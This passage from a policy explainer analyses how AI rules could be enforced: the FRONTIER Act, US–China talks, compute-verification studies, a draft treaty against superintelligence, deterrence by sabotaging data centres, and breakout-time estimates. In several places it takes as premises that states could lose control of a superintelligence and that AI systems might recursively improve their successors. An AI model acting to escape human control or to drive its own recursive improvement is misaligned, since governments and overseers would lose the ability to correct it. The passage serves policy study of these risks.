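Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says nothing about restraining the officials who could shut a model down. An administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring written reasons and reports to Congress, and by barring the president and all other officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's own process. That would rule out a repeat of the June order if the government cited imminent catastrophic risk, but not if it cited a different reason.

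However, courts cannot normally review a provisional order, and 45 days is a long time in this industry. If the suspended model earned 30% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $1.2 billion in profit, nearly as much as the 3% fine, before a judge looked at the evidence. Earlier court review would protect companies better but might leave a dangerous model running until the court ruled.

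An administration could also refuse to use the power. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical about AI safety. State attorneys general could sue for the daily fines under the FRONTIER Act, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. A federal lawsuit would stop states from suing over the same violations until it ended, so an administration friendly to the developer could delay them by filing a weak case and pursuing it slowly.

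Willing officials would still need staff. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, which the Great American AI Act would have raised to $100 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Anthropic takes in even the larger sum in about 13 hours. The FRONTIER Act sets no budget for its new under secretary, and the fees it charges developers cover only the cost of a register. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about a related plan that would let companies release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it. An understaffed agency would then let models through by default. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the same shortage would block safe models.

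### What the states would lose

For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would have pre-empted (overridden) any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock argues that courts would read that phrase broadly and also strike down laws on subjects such as child safety, and concludes that the draft would have done more harm than good. Bullock would accept a bill that replaced only the state laws on frontier safety with stronger federal versions.

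The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. It would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, including the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but leave in place general laws such as those California used to sue OpenAI. Unlike the draft, it has no expiry date. The override has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so the bill as written could leave a year in which nobody could fine a company for breaking its framework.

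Supporters of pre-emption say companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules, and Bullock adds that states lack the staff to run a complicated audit system. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. States have also been much quicker to act than Congress, which had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Permanently overriding state laws would give up that speed in exchange for heavier fines and the emergency power.

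### Developers out of reach

A fine works only on a company that has assets or business to lose in the country that imposes it. According to Hot Air, Chinese developers published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and one model released in November scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that does business in or with the United States, so it could legally apply to some of them. But an American court could not easily collect a fine from them, and no order can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

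Opponents conclude that strict rules would only hold back American companies. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, so one 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of it. Others think the rules would still be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

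Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means, mainly by tightening export controls on chips, and thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions. It is uncertain how long those controls can delay China, since smugglers already get around them.

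## What could stand behind an agreement between states on AI compute?

If the United States and China agreed to slow their AI race, each would need reason to believe that the other was complying. The two governments have begun to talk, but nothing they have announced includes inspections or penalties. Researchers have written far more about how states could detect a breach than about what should follow one. The two boldest proposals for responding to a breach both allow attacks on data centres as a last resort.

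### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official talks between the United States and China on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation called American fears of runaway AI academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

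At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. US companies will have no such federal duty unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or a similar law.

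The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

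A government that broke these promises would risk embarrassment and the end of the talks. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the verification studies say about enforcement

Several studies deliberately leave out penalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes dozens of ways for states to check each other's AI work but excludes enforcement from its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements but set aside the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violations. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only four include off-switches. Koopmanschap and Barten's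 own last resort is cutting power to a whole data centre, which is technically simple once the chips are in one building. But the building is on the suspected state's territory, and that state's police can keep inspectors away from the switch.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also concentrate on detection, but they consider what states should do with evidence that suggests a breach without proving it. They list five responses, from mild to severe:

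1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, company or staff more closely. The cost gives a state a reason to keep clear records in the first place.
3. Use methods that reveal more than states would normally accept, up to letting foreign inspectors read a developer's code.
4. Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
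5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The early steps fit the management school's view that many apparent breaches have innocent causes. Switching off clusters is much more expensive than these steps. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute, a two-week shutdown would waste almost $1 billion.

Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small breaches and has an excuse for each. Suppose the full penalty for a breach is $10 billion, and each of five incidents has a 30% chance of being a real breach. The suspect pays nothing if the other states require proof, but $3 billion per incident, or $15 billion in all, if they scale the penalty to that probability. An honest state with five incidents that looked equally suspicious would pay the same, so honest states have a reason to resist such a rule.

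Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action so that no government can abuse the power, but this would also let a violator's ally block a response.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about penalties. It describes a "pause button" for large training runs, in which governments would license chip production and set quotas. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could lose its production licence, pay fines and lose access to lithography machines and design software. A supplier that secretly moved restricted parts could lose future supplies and face export controls and international sanctions. A company that made false reports to a global chip registry could lose its export rights or its access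 to markets.

These penalties fall on companies, and national regulators would impose most of them. That works if a chipmaker breaks the rules against its government's wishes. If the government itself ordered the breach, it would not revoke the chipmaker's licence, and other states could punish it only by cutting off equipment that it cannot make at home.

### A draft treaty backed by force

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this justifies a halt that might last decades.

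One country can't achieve this alone. If the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, by one estimate. Under the proposal, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition and use their influence to bring in nearly everyone else. Since they don't trust each other, each would check the other's chips and researchers. These checks can expose a secret project, but the coalition would also need means of force to stop a government that breaks the rules openly.

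The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At the speed assumed for Northlight's chips, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

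Enforcement would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at countries outside the treaty. If someone was found to be working towards superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The treaty calls these "protective actions" and treats air strikes as the last resort.

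Scher and colleagues discuss the serious objection that their treaty would leave existing chips in use under supervision, so a state that expelled the inspectors might reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reply that their version keeps the benefits of current AI, and that strong verification and the political will to act would be enough.

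The Security Council took more than thirteen years to impose sanctions on North Korea, so the record on nuclear weapons gives little reason to rely on political will. Governments that believed a breach could kill their own citizens within months might act much faster. But they would have to agree that the breach was that dangerous, and a government that broke the treaty would presumably say that its project was safe.

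### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain each other without first negotiating a treaty. They expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Their argument begins with a government watching a rival try to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it could dominate every other country, or it could lose control of the superintelligence, which could be just as bad for everyone else. Either outcome threatens the watching government's survival, so it will not wait to see what happens.

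A rival state also has the means to sabotage an AI project. Hackers can quietly corrupt a training run, insiders can tamper with the data, and missiles can hit any data centre above ground. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still not keep out hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands these risks expects to lose its project before benefiting from it, and so has no reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the great powers.

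The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. The threat of sabotage as a penalty for refusing an audit is also meant to persuade governments to let inspectors in, which would allow them to show that a data centre only serves ordinary customers.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals cannot reliably see how close a project is to superintelligence, so they may miss a dangerous one or attack a harmless one. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and one houses a dangerous project. Its rival's spies flag a dangerous site 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones. If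 the rival attacked every flagged site, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce such errors. They suggest that an AI system could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was complying, which would protect the site's secrets. They describe this idea as speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system.

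Sabotage could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat of sabotage will depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

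A cyber threat is hard to make credible in advance. A government can parade its missiles, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, its rival will fix the flaw. Attacks can also destroy the monitoring that an agreement needs, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did.

*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because a dangerous advance in AI, unlike a nuclear attack, can be hard to recognize. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, suggests drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and keep producing better successors. This line is clearer than one at superintelligence, but developers may cross it gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code under human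 direction, and an outsider could not easily tell when that direction had become a formality.

### Can a penalty arrive in time?

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after it starts cheating, to gain the advantage the rule was meant to prevent. A response can stop the violator only if the other states detect the breach, attribute it and decide what to do early enough for the response to take effect within that time.

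Suppose a state has 100,000 chips like Northlight's and begins a secret training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model that the treaty is meant to prevent. The run takes 87 days. The table compares three responses, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Days needed to | Economic sanctions | Sabotage | Chip licences that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the run | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attribute it to the government | 15 | 15 | 15 |
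| Decide to respond | 60 | 14 | 0 |
| Make the response effective | 365 | 7 | Up to 30 |
| **Total** | **460** | **56** | **Up to 65** |

Sanctions take effect more than a year after the training run has finished, even if governments decide on them within 60 days. Sabotage takes effect before the run finishes, and letting licences lapse does too if each licence lasts 30 days and the treaty forbids the licensing authority to renew it once inspectors find a breach.

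If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same model would need only a third as much compute a year later, and the run would take 29 days. All three responses would then come too late, which explains why their treaty restricts research as well as chips. With only 10,000 chips, however, the original run would take 870 days, and even sanctions could take effect within a year and a half, before the run finished. A treaty that leaves fewer chips in each country can therefore rely on slower penalties.

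A sanction that comes too late to stop a training run can still deter it, just as fines can deter crimes even though they are imposed afterwards. But a state must expect the sanction to hurt. The threat of an embargo will not deter a state that expects the new model to make it rich or powerful enough to ignore the embargo.

Baker and colleagues note that saving a few hours in verification hardly matters if governments then take days to ask questions and deliberate. They add that tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden runs would make the speed of detection irrelevant.

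### Chips and money withheld in advance

Licences that expire can save more time if renewal depends on a clean inspection. The authority would not have to prove a breach or decide on a penalty, because the chips would stop working unless inspectors confirmed compliance. If inspections were reliable and each licence lasted a week, a cheating state could complete at most about a quarter of a 29-day training run.

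Al Ramiah and colleagues say that manufacturers could add a licensing system to existing AI chips through a software update, perhaps after a year of research, but that a well-funded opponent could tamper with it. A government that wanted to break a treaty would be such an opponent.

Suppliers could also deliver chips in batches, each after a clean inspection. A violator would automatically lose later batches but keep the chips it already had. This gives the United States limited leverage over China, because American rules already deny China the best chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

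The United States could threaten to cut off China's supply of better chips only if it were already selling them to China. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of today's broad bans and bring American companies more revenue. Such sales would make the threat possible, but they would also leave China with more chips if it broke the agreement.

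Each state could also pay a deposit in advance to a neutral bank, which would hand it to the other side if inspectors found a breach. This would remove the delay in deciding on a penalty and collecting it, although it would not stop the training run. By Becker's condition, if cheating is worth $200 billion to a state and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit must exceed $400 billion to deter cheating.

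Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. Russia had not agreed to this penalty beforehand, so the case is weak evidence of whether an agreed deposit would deter anyone, but it shows that even a large, fast financial penalty may not stop a government that is already committed. It would also be hard to find a bank that both sides trusted to hold the deposit, since Switzerland, which is traditionally neutral, joined the sanctions on Russia.

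### Who could punish the United States or China?

The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, they are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states may join later. This membership reflects who has the power to act, but the United States and China would each help judge any case against itself.

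Other countries control parts of the chip supply and could help to cut off China. They are much less likely to cut off the United States, since several of them depend on it for their defence. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, VOA reported. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, were not among the ten.

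China, however, can hurt the United States directly. In October 2025 it announced wide restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Within weeks the two countries reached a truce. China suspended the restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each side had something the other wanted, so neither needed a court or a council to make the other act. The same pressure could support an AI agreement, but only if a government were willing to disrupt its own trade over a suspected training run.

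The simplest penalty is reciprocity. If one side breaks the limit, the other resumes its own race. This needs no third party and is easy to carry out for a state that wants to compete. Under the condition that Downs and colleagues applied to tariffs, the threat works if the head start from cheating is worth less than the future benefits the cheat would lose. Suppose a pause is worth $50 billion a year to each side and both value next year's benefit at 95% of this year's. Ending the pause permanently would then cost the cheat 19 times $50 billion, or $950 billion.

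A country that cheats gets a head start that lasts until the other side notices and restarts its own work. If detection and attribution take 35 days and restarting a paused project takes another 45, the head start is 80 days. This may not matter much if progress is slow, but if a few months' lead would let one country dominate the other, the cheating country may never suffer the lost benefits that are supposed to deter it. Good inspections make reciprocity a stronger threat by shortening the head start.

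Reciprocity also protects the leading country better than the one behind it. By Amodei's estimate, the United States could still have much of its lead if China cheated for 80 days. If the United States cheated for that long, China would resume the race 80 days further behind. China might therefore ask for more than a promise of reciprocity, such as inspectors in American data centres or a supply of better chips.

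If both governments fear losing control of AI, each would expect a resumed race to endanger its own country as well as the one that cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that considered superintelligence deadly would have a strong reason not to carry out its threat to resume the race, and a rival that knew this might risk cheating.

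Reciprocity may be enough to back smaller promises. If China stopped reporting AI incidents, the United States could stop too, and neither would gain a decisive advantage from a few weeks without reports. According to VOA, Chris McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Exchanging incident reports would give both governments practice in judging whether the other's reports were true, though it would not limit anyone's compute.
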